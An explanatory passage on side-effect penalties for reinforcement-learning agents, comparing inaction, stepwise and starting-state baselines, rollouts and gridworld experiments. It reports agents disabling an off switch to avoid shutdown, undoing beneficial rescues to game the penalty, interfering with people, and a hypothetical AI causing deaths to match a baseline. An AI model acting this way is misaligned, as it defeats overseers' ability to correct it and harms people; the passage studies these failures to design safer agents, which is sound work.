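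The agent has this incentive only if the episode continues after the reward, since otherwise the penalty has no time to build up, and only if undoing the task loses fewer points than it saves. In the 2018 environment, the agent lost no points for moving. If it had lost more than 15 points for putting the vase back, the agent in the 20-step example would have left the vase alone, though a fixed deduction no longer deters the agent once the episode is long enough.

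Finally, offsetting requires a deviation measure that penalizes the rescue. In an example with only two states, "vase whole" and "vase broken", where the agent can break the vase in one step, the baseline is "vase broken". With absolute changes and no discounting, relative reachability gives a penalty of ½ for a whole vase, because the agent can reach a state that is out of reach in the copy. If only decreases count and reachability has a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 0.005, because the broken state is one step further away than in the copy. Even this small penalty is enough to make the agent put the vase back if doing so doesn't reduce its reward. If only decreases count and there is no discounting, the penalty is 0, as it is for any reversible change, and the agent has nothing to offset. In the gridworld experiments, most of the measures that penalized the rescue led the agent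 to put the vase back.

The calculations are the same as for the sushi, with "vase whole" in place of *x*₀ and "vase broken" in place of *x*₁. In both cases the agent prevents an event that happens in the copy. The designer wants the agent to allow the event in the restaurant and prevent it in the vase environment, but the states and their reachability are the same. Only the task reward could distinguish the two situations, and in the vase environment the agent receives that reward at a single moment.

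Lindner and colleagues explain why it is hard for a designer to avoid rewarding the act of removing the vase instead of its survival. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, even though the task is worth doing for its consequences. Except in simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence. Those left out get a reward of zero, which the penalty then makes negative.

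The consequences can involve much more than a vase. In Arbital's example, an AI cures cancer with as little impact as possible, measured against a world in which it did nothing. The cure lowers the death rate, as intended, but this also deviates from the baseline. The AI therefore arranges for other people to die so that the annual number of deaths stays the same.

### Changes that people have come to rely on

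In the vase example, the two worlds differ by one vase and the penalty per step stays constant. In a populated world, the difference may grow over time. Patients who survive cancer because of the agent take jobs and have children, none of which happens in the copy. If the difference grows, so does the penalty, which gives the agent more reason to bring the actual world back towards the baseline.

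Some such changes may come from actions that the designer never approved. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that took some drastic action before it had any impact penalty, or because another incentive outweighed the penalty at the time. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent should now reverse as much of the change as it can, and the baseline does not account for the harm that the reversal might do. They consider long delays the most dangerous, because other agents and people may have made decisions based on the change. They are less worried about short delays, after which some undoing is useful, such as closing a door that the agent opened on its way out.

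Suppose an agent builds a footbridge as part of a delivery task. Removing it the same evening would probably inconvenience few people. Ten years later, people have bought houses on the far side and a school has opened there. The baseline world has no bridge, so removing the bridge would still bring the two worlds closer in that respect, but it would now cut children off from their school. The houses and the school are also deviations from the baseline if nobody would have built them without the bridge. A deviation measure that compares what the agent can reach may not capture any of this harm, because the agent may be able to cross the river without a bridge.

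### Using the comparison without training on it

Agents offset their effects in response to a penalty, so offsetting matters less when the comparison is only used to judge an agent afterwards. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses it this way. SafeLife is a set of test levels on a grid where patterns of cells grow, move and die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones, and it can easily damage neutral green patterns nearby. To score the damage, the test advances a copy of the starting board by as many steps as the agent took and compares the green cells on the two boards. Because the patterns can develop unpredictably, it compares samples of many states instead of a single pair.

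Simulating the copy takes a lot of computation, so Wainwright and Eckersley consider it most suitable for the end of an episode. They also restrict the score to testing, since an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy this particular test rather than to avoid side effects in general. The designers know which cells are neutral, so they can leave the intended results of the task out of the comparison. A training penalty lacks this advantage because the agent is not supposed to know which cells are neutral.

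Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a world without the agent to define when an AI has made things worse. Their model of the environment has a separate set of transition probabilities for the case in which nobody deploys the agent, so they don't need a no-op. The baseline value is

V^∅ = E[Σₜ γᵗ *r**(*s*ₜ₊₁)]

where the states follow those separate probabilities and *r** is the reward function that represents what the designer really wants. Performance below V^∅ is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below it, but that is hardly a catastrophe, so the definition of catastrophe also takes into account how far performance falls towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences.

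This comparison uses the values of two histories rather than their states. If the designer wants the vase whole, rescuing it puts the agent above the baseline and breaking it again loses that gain, so the agent has no reason to offset the rescue. However, someone has to know *r**, including the value it gives to everything outside the task, and side-effect penalties exist because designers can't write that down.

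## Comparing with doing nothing for one step

Under the inaction baseline, the agent keeps losing points for a rescued vase because the copy of the world never contains the rescue. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this effect. At every step, the designer replaces the copy with a new one, made from the actual world just before the agent's latest action. In the new copy, the agent takes the no-op instead, and everything else goes on as usual. The penalty measures the difference between the results of the action and the no-op.

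With I(*s*) again standing for the state that follows *s* when the agent takes the no-op, the baseline is

*s*′ₜ₊₁ = I(*s*ₜ)

The inaction baseline has I(*s*′ₜ) on the right. Without the prime, the copy starts from the state the agent has actually reached, which includes the effects of everything it has done so far. In a world that never changes by itself, I(*s*ₜ) = *s*ₜ, so the comparison is with the state just before the action. When a conveyor belt is running, I(*s*ₜ) differs from *s*ₜ. If the sushi is about to reach the hungry person, the person also eats it in the copy, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal.

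### The one-step penalty

Turner and colleagues call their method attainable utility preservation. Its penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, no-op)|

Here Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary function *i* if it took action *a* now and from then on did its best for function *i*. The penalty is thus the total amount by which this one action raises or lowers the agent's prospects on the auxiliary functions, compared with waiting for a step. The agent's total reward is

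R(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*), with Scale(*s*) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(*s*, no-op)

Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, one that rewards the agent for being next to an intact vase and one that rewards it for standing at the window. If the agent waits, it could collect 8 on the vase function and 10 on the window function. If it walks through the vase, these become 2 and 10.5. The penalty before scaling is 6 + 0.5 = 6.5. Dividing this by the scale, 18, and multiplying by λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the agent loses about 0.24 points.

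The scaling also sets an upper limit on λ. In most of the test environments, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward. The penalty for that last action therefore equals Scale(*s*) before scaling and λ after it, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ points, or 0.33 when λ = 0.67. If λ is greater than 1, this value is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

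Later versions keep the one-step comparison but combine the results differently. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) divides the sum by the number of auxiliary functions instead of by the scale. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also takes an average, but counts only the functions on which the action leaves the agent worse off than the no-op would.

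This penalty is easier to compute than one based on the inaction baseline. An agent can learn both Q-values by trial and error, without a model of its environment. The penalty also depends only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to know how long it has been running. Turner and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, converges on the penalized reward under the usual conditions.

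Naiff and Goel describe the difference as one between causal and counterfactual reasoning. With a stepwise comparison, the agent predicts what will happen if it does nothing now, whereas the inaction baseline requires it to work out what the world would be like if it had never acted. That presumably gets harder over time, as the two histories diverge.

### Why undoing no longer pays

In the vase version of the conveyor belt, the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Let *c* be the weighted penalty each time the agent moves the vase on or off the belt, and ignore discounting and any points lost by walking around. The agent loses *c* points when it lifts the vase off, because the vase is still on the belt in the copy for that step. At the next step, the copy starts with the vase already safe. If the agent does nothing from then on, the two worlds stay identical, so it receives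 no further penalty and finishes with 50 − *c* points.

If the agent puts the vase back, it is penalized again, because the vase stays off the belt in the copy for that step. It finishes with 50 − 2*c*. With *c* = 1, the totals are 49 for leaving the vase alone and 48 for putting it back, whether the run lasts 20 steps or 60. Under the inaction baseline, the totals after 20 steps were 33 and 48.

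This works even if the two interventions incur different penalties. No deviation measure in common use gives a negative penalty, so a second intervention can never recover points the agent lost on the first. At worst, the second intervention incurs no penalty, as when the measure counts only irreversible losses, and the agent is indifferent about whether to make it. The size of *c* affects only whether the agent rescues the vase at all, which it won't do if *c* is above 50.

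In gridworld tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents using the stepwise inaction baseline did not put the vase back, whichever deviation measure they used. Turner and colleagues changed only the baseline in their method and found that the agent put the vase back under inaction but not under stepwise inaction. A post that summarizes the work, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, treats stepwise inaction as simply the better of the two baselines.

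Lindner and colleagues' conclusion that the stepwise baseline removes all offsetting incentives holds when undoing takes a separate action, but it can fail when a single action also triggers the undoing. Suppose pressing a button makes a machine take the vase off the belt and put it back two steps later. If the penalty takes later consequences into account, pressing the button looks almost harmless, since the vase ends up broken either way. The agent collects its 50 points and might receive a smaller penalty than it would for a lasting rescue.

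The same reasoning rules out interference under the 2020 definition. Without the task, an agent that always takes the no-op scores 0, and every other policy scores 0 or less. In the two-state version of the sushi example, the agent must act at every step to hold back the dish, so with relative reachability and absolute changes it loses ½ per step before weighting. With γ = 0.9, the total penalty is 4.5β, the same as the starting-state baseline gave the agent for letting the person eat.

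An agent that does nothing gets no penalty, even when someone needs help. In one of the grids used in *Considerate Self-imagination*, a large vat that the agent could smash stood on the shortest route to the goal. At the end of training, only about 4% of vats survived without a penalty, compared with 99.5% with the one-step penalty. The researchers then put a trapped person in the vat. The unpenalized agent freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, apparently because the vat was in its way, while the penalized agent did so in 0.3%. The person would also still be trapped after a no-op, so the agent is penalized for smashing the vat but not for leaving them there. Rescues rose to 99.8% once the researchers added a reward for improving the other person's prospects, which they also computed by comparing each action with the no-op.

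The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for its route as well as for where it ends up. If nothing else in a room changes, an agent that walks to the far wall and back has no penalty at the end under the inaction baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, it has received a small penalty for every step that altered how soon it could reach things. Turner and colleagues found that a low discount factor led to large penalties for movement for this reason, and they got their best results with a value of about 0.996. But an agent in such a room can't reduce the penalty for a large change by splitting it into small ones, because the penalties for the small changes, before scaling and discounting, add up to at least as much as the penalty for the large one.

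### Three assumptions about how the world is arranged

Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it when they see what has gone wrong. In the meantime, the agent should keep the world in a state where it could still do well on the correct reward function, which nobody has written down yet. The choice of baseline then depends on what one believes keeps the world in that state.

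They match each baseline with a belief about how the world comes to be well arranged. The starting-state baseline suits a world that somebody had already arranged well when the agent began. The inaction baseline suits a world in which processes already under way will arrange things well if the agent leaves them alone. The stepwise baseline suits a world in which such processes keep rearranging things in response to the agent's actions. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats this account unchanged.

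Suppose a warehouse robot starts work at eight in the morning. The starting-state baseline makes sense if the staff want the shelves to stay as they are at eight, and the inaction baseline makes sense if the day's deliveries and restocking would go well without the robot. At nine, the robot leaves a pallet in an aisle, and a forklift driver sees it and stacks the next delivery somewhere else. If the robot had never moved, those crates would be in their usual place, so the inaction baseline counts their new position against the robot for the rest of the day. This gives the robot a reason to carry the crates back, or to stop the driver from putting them there.

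Under the stepwise baseline, the robot loses points when it puts the pallet down. From then on, the copy also includes the pallet and the driver's response to it. The robot therefore loses nothing while the driver stacks the crates elsewhere, and it would lose points for carrying them back. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say the baseline allows for the responses of people and other agents in the environment.

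It also helps with two earlier examples. An agent that has cured people of a fatal disease no longer loses points at every later step for the things they break, so it has much less reason to put them in stasis. A penalty that looks far ahead might still count some of the breakages when the agent cures them. An agent that built a footbridge ten years ago has no incentive to tear it down, because the bridge, the houses and the school are all in the copy.

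The assumption is weakest when nobody notices what the agent has done. The driver can work around a pallet in the aisle, but can't respond to an unnoticed crack that the robot has made in a pipe behind a wall. The copy includes the cracked pipe just as it includes the pallet.

### Effects that become part of the new normal

Because each copy starts from the latest actual state, the penalty has only one chance to count an effect, which is at the step when the agent acts. An effect that it misses then becomes part of every later baseline. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Suppose the fall takes three steps and the agent does nothing after letting go:

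| Step | Actual world | World in which the agent did nothing for that step | Is the vase worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the agent lets go) | Vase in the air, intact | Vase in the agent's grip, intact | Not yet |
| 2 | Vase further down, intact | Vase further down, intact | No |
| 3 | Vase broken on the pavement | Vase broken on the pavement | No |

At step 1, only the position of the vase differs. When the vase breaks, the agent is already doing nothing, so the vase also breaks in the baseline. A penalty based only on the vase's current condition therefore never counts the breakage. With the inaction baseline, the penalty would count it from step 3 onward, because the vase would still be whole if the agent had never picked it up.

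How much of the side effect the penalty misses also depends on the deviation measure. Attainable utility can register the loss at step 1 if the agent has no way of catching the vase, because the agent can then no longer achieve any goal that needs the vase intact. If the agent could still catch it at step 2, the Q-value for letting go stays high, because it assumes the agent will do its best for the auxiliary function from the next step on, and an agent with a goal that involved the vase would catch it. The two Q-values are then almost equal and the penalty is close to zero, although the actual agent has other things to do and lets the vase fall.

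Turner and colleagues work through a case of this kind with an off switch. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. The only auxiliary function gives it 1 point for every step it is still running. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at step 1 is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points on that function. Waiting for one step is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 249, because an agent that wanted to keep running could still disable the switch at step 2. The unscaled penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actually being shut down would make it 250. On later steps, the switch is already disabled in both states being compared, so the agent is never penalized for the other 249. In their experiments, an agent trained with the one-step penalty alone disabled the switch at the default weight. The usual fix is to simulate several steps of inaction from both states before comparing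 them.

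## Using inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects

In the off-switch example, the agent loses 1 point instead of 250 for disabling the switch, because it could still disable the switch after waiting one step. Turner and colleagues conclude that the one-step comparison gives too small a penalty whenever the best policy for an auxiliary function would produce the same gain one step later.

Their remedy is to make the simulated agent wait longer before it starts optimizing the auxiliary function. An inaction rollout is a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The penalty compares the rollout that starts after the agent's action with the one that starts after a no-op.

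### Simulating two futures

Suppose the agent acts in state *s*ₜ and reaches *s*ₜ₊₁. Had it taken the no-op, it would have reached *s*′ₜ₊₁ = I(*s*ₜ). The designer's program then applies I over and over to both states:

after the action: *s*ₜ₊₁, I(*s*ₜ₊₁), I(I(*s*ₜ₊₁)), …

after the no-op: *s*′ₜ₊₁, I(*s*′ₜ₊₁), I(I(*s*′ₜ₊₁)), …

The deviation measure compares states at the same position in the two lists. If the agent has just let go of a vase high above a street, the vase falls and breaks in the upper list but stays in the agent's grip in the lower one. The penalty can therefore count the breakage as soon as the agent lets go, before the real vase breaks.

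In the off-switch example, if the agent has disabled the switch, it is still running in every state of the upper list. In the lower list, it waits through both steps in which it could have disabled the switch, and then it shuts down. Comparing the lists after the shutdown gives the correct difference, 1/(1 − γ) = 250.

The larger figure is enough to change what the agent does. If staying on is the only auxiliary goal and the scaling term stays at 249, the value of waiting for one step, then Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67 gives a penalty for disabling the switch of 0.67 × 1/249, or about 0.003 points, under the one-step comparison. With rollouts, the penalty is about 0.67. Reaching the goal square is worth 0.33 points after its own penalty, so the agent gains by disabling the switch under the one-step comparison but loses by it with rollouts.

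*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* prefers the stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalize inaction and penalizes each effect only once. Rollouts keep both properties. If the agent takes the no-op, both rollouts start from the same state and stay identical, at least in a world without chance events. The agent therefore gets no further penalty for standing idle while the vase falls.

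Rollouts also give the agent a stronger reason to leave a rescued vase alone. Under a measure that counts only irreversible losses, an agent using the one-step comparison was indifferent about putting the vase back on the conveyor belt. With rollouts, the vase breaks in the future where the agent puts it back and survives in the future where the agent does nothing, so the agent loses points for putting it back.

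The inaction baseline needs rollouts less, because it counts a breakage whenever it happens during the run. But if the run ends before the breakage, for example because the agent has reached its goal, even this baseline misses it. Turner and colleagues also used rollouts for their agents with the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues used them only with stepwise inaction in the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability.

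### Comparing at one later time

The simplest way to use the two futures is to compare their states at one later time. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, planning agents simulated an action followed by no-ops until time step 9, simulated only no-ops over the same period, and compared the auxiliary values of the two final states. Those values came from an agent that had already learned them by trial and error, so the planning agents needed the simulation only to reach the final states.

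A single comparison misses effects that come later. If a vase on a long belt is still whole at step 9 in both futures, and the agent could still lift it off, the two final states have almost the same auxiliary values. The belt may carry the vase over the edge at step 12, but the penalty doesn't include that.

The comparison always falls at step 9, so later actions also have less time to show their effects, with about eight steps for an action at step 1 and about two for an action at step 7. An effect that takes five steps to appear therefore counts early in the run but may not count later, which gives the agent a reason to delay such actions. Comparing a fixed number of steps after each action would avoid this, but it would still miss effects that take longer than that to appear.

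The comparison also misses effects that end before it takes place. Suppose an action cuts the power to a building for three steps, and then the power comes back by itself. At step 9, the lights are on in both futures, so the penalty does not count the outage.

### Adding up all later times

Krakovna and colleagues' version compares the whole of both futures and gives less weight to later times. For any source of value V, such as the reachability of a certain state or the attainable reward on an auxiliary function, they define the rollout value of a state *s* as

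RV(*s*) = (1 − γ) [V(*s*) + γV(I(*s*)) + γ²V(I(I(*s*))) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average of V over the simulated future. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The penalty applies the usual function f to the difference RV(*s*′) − RV(*s*) for each source of value, then combines the results. The function f either counts only decreases or takes the absolute value of the change.

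Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. For simplicity, let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. After the action, V is 1, 1, 0, 0, and so on, which gives a rollout value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have stayed whole, with a rollout value of 1. The penalty, before weighting, is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81.

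That is γ², and in general a vase that breaks *n* steps later costs the agent γⁿ. The table sets this beside a single comparison eight steps after the action:

| Steps until the vase breaks | Single comparison after 8 steps | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.61 |

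The discounted sum has no sharp cut-off, but with γ = 0.9 it gives almost no weight to a breakage 50 steps away. It does penalize the power cut. If the lights go out one step after the action and stay off for three steps, the penalty is 0.9 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.24. In the off-switch example, the penalty is about 249 instead of 250, because the agent could still save itself in the first state after the no-op.

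No program can add up infinitely many terms one by one, but there is a shortcut. The rollout value of a state depends only on that state and on the rollout value of the next one:

RV(*s*) = (1 − γ)V(*s*) + γRV(I(*s*))

To find the rollout values for the vase on the belt, we work backwards from the breakage. A broken vase stays broken, so its rollout value is 0. One step before the breakage, the value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. One step earlier, just after the agent has put the vase down, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, as before. A program can look these values up in a table instead of simulating the same future again each time the agent acts.

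The recursion printed in Krakovna and colleagues' 2019 version multiplies the second term by 1 − γ as well, which contradicts the paper's own sum and is probably a misprint. With this recursion, the penalty barely accounts for delayed effects. In the vase example, the two rollout values become 0.1090 and 0.1099, and the penalty drops from 0.81 to 0.0009.

In a world that never changes by itself, I(*s*) = *s* and the rollout value is V(*s*), so the penalty is the same as without rollouts. Rollouts matter only where something keeps moving after the agent has stopped, such as a belt, a falling object or a person.

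Averaging before comparing also lets losses at one time cancel gains at another. For example, suppose a shop would stay open for seven steps and then close for good, but the agent's action keeps it closed for those seven steps and open ever after. If V is 1 whenever the shop is open and γ is 0.9, the rollout values are 0.52 without the action and 0.48 with it, so the penalty is about 0.04, even though the shop's state differs at every step. Taking the absolute difference at each step and then averaging would give 1. The rollout version of the unreachability measure does compare the futures step by step, based on how hard it would be at each time to get from the actual future to the corresponding state in the other future.

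### A model and a horizon

One of the main attractions of the one-step penalty is that an agent can learn it by trial and error. Rollouts lose this advantage because the agent needs a model of what happens when it does nothing in order to simulate waiting. It doesn't need a model of its other actions if it computes the penalty after acting, since it can observe the state its action produced. An agent that plans ahead has to predict that state too.

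In their 2019 experiments, both groups gave their agents perfect models. An agent that has to learn its model will make mistakes, and they add up over a rollout. If each simulated step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 50-step rollout has only a 61% chance of being entirely right. Some mistakes are also systematic. For example, if the agent has never waited beside a moving belt and so expects it to stand still, the rollout adds nothing to the penalty.

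Simulation also takes computing time. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent had four moves and a no-op, so at every decision it had to simulate up to five futures and evaluate 30 auxiliary functions at the end of each. This takes little computation on a grid. Relative reachability takes more because its exact form requires computing the reachability of every state from every other, which means 100 million pairs for 10,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact computation isn't feasible for anything much more complex than their gridworlds, and suggest using a limited set of representative states instead.

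The simulated horizon must be long enough to include the delayed effects, which Naiff and Goel identify as a weakness of comparisons with future inaction. In Turner and colleagues' version, the designer sets the horizon directly. In the discounted sum, γ limits it gradually by giving later steps less weight. At γ = 0.9, the first seven simulated steps carry just over half the weight, and at γ = 0.996, about the first 173 do. Krakovna and colleagues use the same γ for side effects as for the task reward, so an agent that gives little weight to distant rewards will also give little weight to distant damage.

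A longer horizon can discourage useful actions. If an agent builds a footbridge and the rollout covers the next ten years, the penalty will include the houses and the school that people later build on the far side. The agent is penalized for them only once, but the penalty may be large enough to stop it from building the bridge. A horizon of a few days would exclude the school, but it would also exclude a crack in a pier that takes a year to bring the bridge down. Neither the deviation measure nor the horizon distinguishes the harmful effect from the beneficial one.

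### Where the recursion assumes certainty

The recursion treats I(*s*) as a single state. That is correct only if the environment is deterministic, meaning that doing nothing in a given state always leads to the same next state. If a gust of wind might knock the vase over, I(*s*) has several possible values. Replacing RV(I(*s*)) with its average over those possibilities gives the expected rollout value. But the penalty then compares two averages, and no longer reflects whether the vase would have survived in the world the agent is actually in.

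The assumption can also fail when the world is regular but the state leaves something out. Suppose a machine switches itself off after ten minutes of waiting and the state doesn't record how long it has waited. The same state can then be followed by a running machine or by one that is off. Krakovna and colleagues found that the assumption failed in Turner and colleagues' off-switch environment, so they could not use their recursion for the problem that had shown the need for rollouts. They reported no results for stepwise inaction there and referred readers to Turner and colleagues, who had compared the futures at a single later time.

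### What the simulated agent does after its action

Both versions assume that the agent acts once and then stops. Lindner and colleagues object that many sensible actions are only the first part of a sequence. In their example, the agent may jump, but in the rollout it can't do anything to land.

For example, suppose a robot jumps over a ditch and will be damaged two steps after take-off unless it adjusts its legs in the air. Let V be 1 while the robot is intact and 0 once it is damaged, with γ = 0.9 as before. In the rollout after take-off, the robot never adjusts its legs, so it receives a penalty of 0.81 for a crash that won't happen. At the next step it does adjust them. The baseline is now a robot that does nothing in mid-air and crashes one step later, with a rollout value of 0.1. If the penalty counts absolute changes, the robot receives another 0.9 for avoiding the crash. The total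 penalty is 1.71, even though the jump did no harm. Penalizing only decreases would remove the 0.9 but not the 0.81.

The robot gets the same advance penalty for taking off whether or not it later lands safely. This matters more when the task itself gives the agent no reason to prevent the harm.

Lindner and colleagues still consider inaction the natural choice for the baseline future, but they propose developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy, for the future after the agent's action. The simulated robot would then jump and land as the real one does, and the penalty would no longer include the imaginary crash.

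They don't work out the consequences, some of which are awkward. The agent would need a model of all its actions, since its policy may use any of them. The penalty would also depend on the policy it is used to train, so the penalty for the same action in the same state could change whenever the policy did. Turner and colleagues' proof that Q-learning converges doesn't cover a reward that changes in this way.

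A more serious problem is that the simulated future would contain everything the agent is going to do later. Suppose the agent that makes an omelette worth 50 points, with a weighted penalty of 5 for breaking the eggs, breaks them with its tenth action. Under inaction rollouts, it loses 5 points once. If the rollouts follow its own policy, it is penalized after each of the ten actions, because the broken eggs appear in the simulated future from the first action on. With γ = 0.9 in the rollouts and no other discounting, the total penalty is about 33 points. With longer preparations, it approaches 50, the full value of the omelette. The agent would also be penalized for waiting, because an agent that takes the no-op now still intends to break the eggs later.

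The obvious fix is to simulate the agent's policy after both the action and the no-op. Waiting then incurs no penalty again, but the off-switch problem comes back. If an agent about to knock over a vase waits one step and then resumes its policy, it knocks the vase over one step later. The two futures differ only in their first state, so with γ = 0.9 the penalty is 0.1 instead of 1. In general, the penalty is 1 − γ times the full amount, which is 1 out of 250 at γ = 0.996.

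Naiff and Goel consider a related scheme in which the agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps and compares the outcome with τ steps of inaction. They point out that this is the inaction baseline, restarted at the beginning of each window. It reduces to the stepwise comparison without rollouts when the window is one step long, and to the ordinary inaction baseline when the window is as long as the run. The robot can jump and land within the window without extra penalty. But it can also rescue a vase, collect its reward and put the vase back before the window ends, and an effect that appears after the window is not counted, because the next baseline already includes its cause. Naiff and Goel still think the compromise may be worthwhile, since any offsetting would be limited to a short period.

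Leaving the simulated agent idle can also make sense, because an inaction rollout estimates what would happen if somebody switched the agent off straight after its action. If people might do that, a jump that ends in a crash unless the robot keeps working is risky to start. A penalty at take-off is then reasonable, and it gives the robot a reason to look for a bridge instead. A rollout of the agent's own policy assumes that nobody will interrupt the plan. Lindner and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for agents whose ordinary work consists of movements that they can't safely break off, such as walking, flying or driving.

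## Experiments that vary the baseline

In 2019, two groups tested whether the baselines produce the predicted behaviour. Both compared agents whose penalties differed only in the baseline, using small gridworlds that were each designed to reveal one kind of misbehaviour.

### Three baselines and eight versions of the measure

The 2019 version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper on relative reachability combines each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Each measure can be discounted or undiscounted, and the last two can count either decreases or absolute changes. The paper leaves out undiscounted attainable utility because it had trouble converging, so each baseline is combined with eight versions of the measures.

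Two of the test worlds are the conveyor belts with the sushi and the vase. In the third, the Box world, a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, but on a slightly longer route it pushes the box to the side, where it can still move it. The agent earns 50 points for completing the task in every world, and loses 1 point per move only in the Box world.

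The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every pair of state and action. Their rate of random exploration fell from 100% to zero over 9,000 episodes, and they then ran for another 1,000 without exploring. Krakovna and colleagues scored them with a performance function the agents could not observe and averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the behaviour the designer wants, and 0 means the misbehaviour the world is designed to test for.

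| World and deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sushi** | | | |
| Unreachability | Good | Good | Good |
| Relative reachability, attainable utility | Interferes | Good | Good |
| **Vase** | | | |
| Undiscounted unreachability; undiscounted relative reachability, decreases only | Good | Good | Good |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Good | Mixed | Good |
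| The other five versions | Good | Offsets | Good |
| **Box** | | | |
| Unreachability | Box in corner | Box in corner | Box in corner |
| Relative reachability, attainable utility | Good | Good | Good |

In the Sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. Unreachability did not make the agent interfere, but only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did. It failed in the Box world for the same reason, since it penalized pushing the box into the corner no more than pushing it aside.

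In the Vase world, the inaction baseline led to offsetting with most measures. The undiscounted measures that ignore gains did not lead to offsetting, because they do not penalize a reversible rescue. Attainable utility with decreases only should have led to offsetting every time but did so only sometimes, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete convergence.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the Sushi world, 0.98 in the Vase world and 0 in the Box world. It had no reason to touch the sushi or to put the vase back, and it usually did neither. The Sushi and Vase worlds test whether a penalty makes a harmless agent worse. Only the Box world tests whether a penalty prevents damage, and it can't distinguish the starting-state baseline from the inaction baseline, because nothing there moves unless the agent moves it.

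The failures are more informative than the successes because of how the weight was chosen. For every penalty in every world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden performance. A score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight weights prevented the misbehaviour. A score of 1 means that at least one weight worked, but a designer who can't measure the hidden performance might not find it, and a weight that works in one world may not work in another.

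All versions of relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds when the baseline was stepwise inaction. When it was inaction, the only version that clearly did well in all three was undiscounted relative reachability that counts only decreases.

### Changing one part of the penalty at a time

Turner and colleagues started from a complete method and changed its parts one by one. The complete method uses attainable utility with absolute changes, the stepwise inaction baseline and inaction rollouts. They tested it in five worlds:

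- **Options:** the agent can push a crate into a corner on the way to its goal, as in the Box world.
- **Damage:** a person paces back and forth across the agent's route, and the agent should not bump into them.
- **Correction:** the agent will be shut down before it reaches the goal unless it disables an off switch within two steps.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back.
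- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

Each run lasted at most 20 steps. Completing the task earned 1 point, and causing the side effect subtracted 2 points in a hidden score. In the Correction world, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the off-switch, so the best it can do is accept shutdown and earn nothing.

All the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, except a standard Q-learner without a penalty and a "model-free" agent that learned the one-step penalty by trial and error. The planners based on attainable utility shared the same auxiliary values, discount factor and weight, so the first three agents in the table differ only in their baseline.

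| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method (stepwise inaction) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| With the inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| With the starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| With decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free, one-step penalty | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
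| Relative reachability (inaction, decreases only) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The starting-state agent went out of its way to stop the pallet, and the inaction agent put the vase back on the belt. Both failures match those that Krakovna and colleagues reported, although the agents here planned ahead instead of learning the penalized task by trial and error. The agent without a penalty again passed the two worlds that test for perverse incentives.

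The Correction world mostly tests parts of the design other than the baseline. The agents whose penalty counted only decreases failed it, as did the model-free agent, which looked only one step ahead. The length of the rollouts made no difference as long as they covered the relevant events.

Relative reachability failed in Offset because of its inaction baseline and in Correction because it counts only decreases. Turner and colleagues therefore predicted that it would pass all five worlds if it used a stepwise inaction baseline and counted absolute changes, but they didn't test that combination. The results of Krakovna and colleagues support the prediction for the box, vase and sushi, but include no stepwise results for the off switch.

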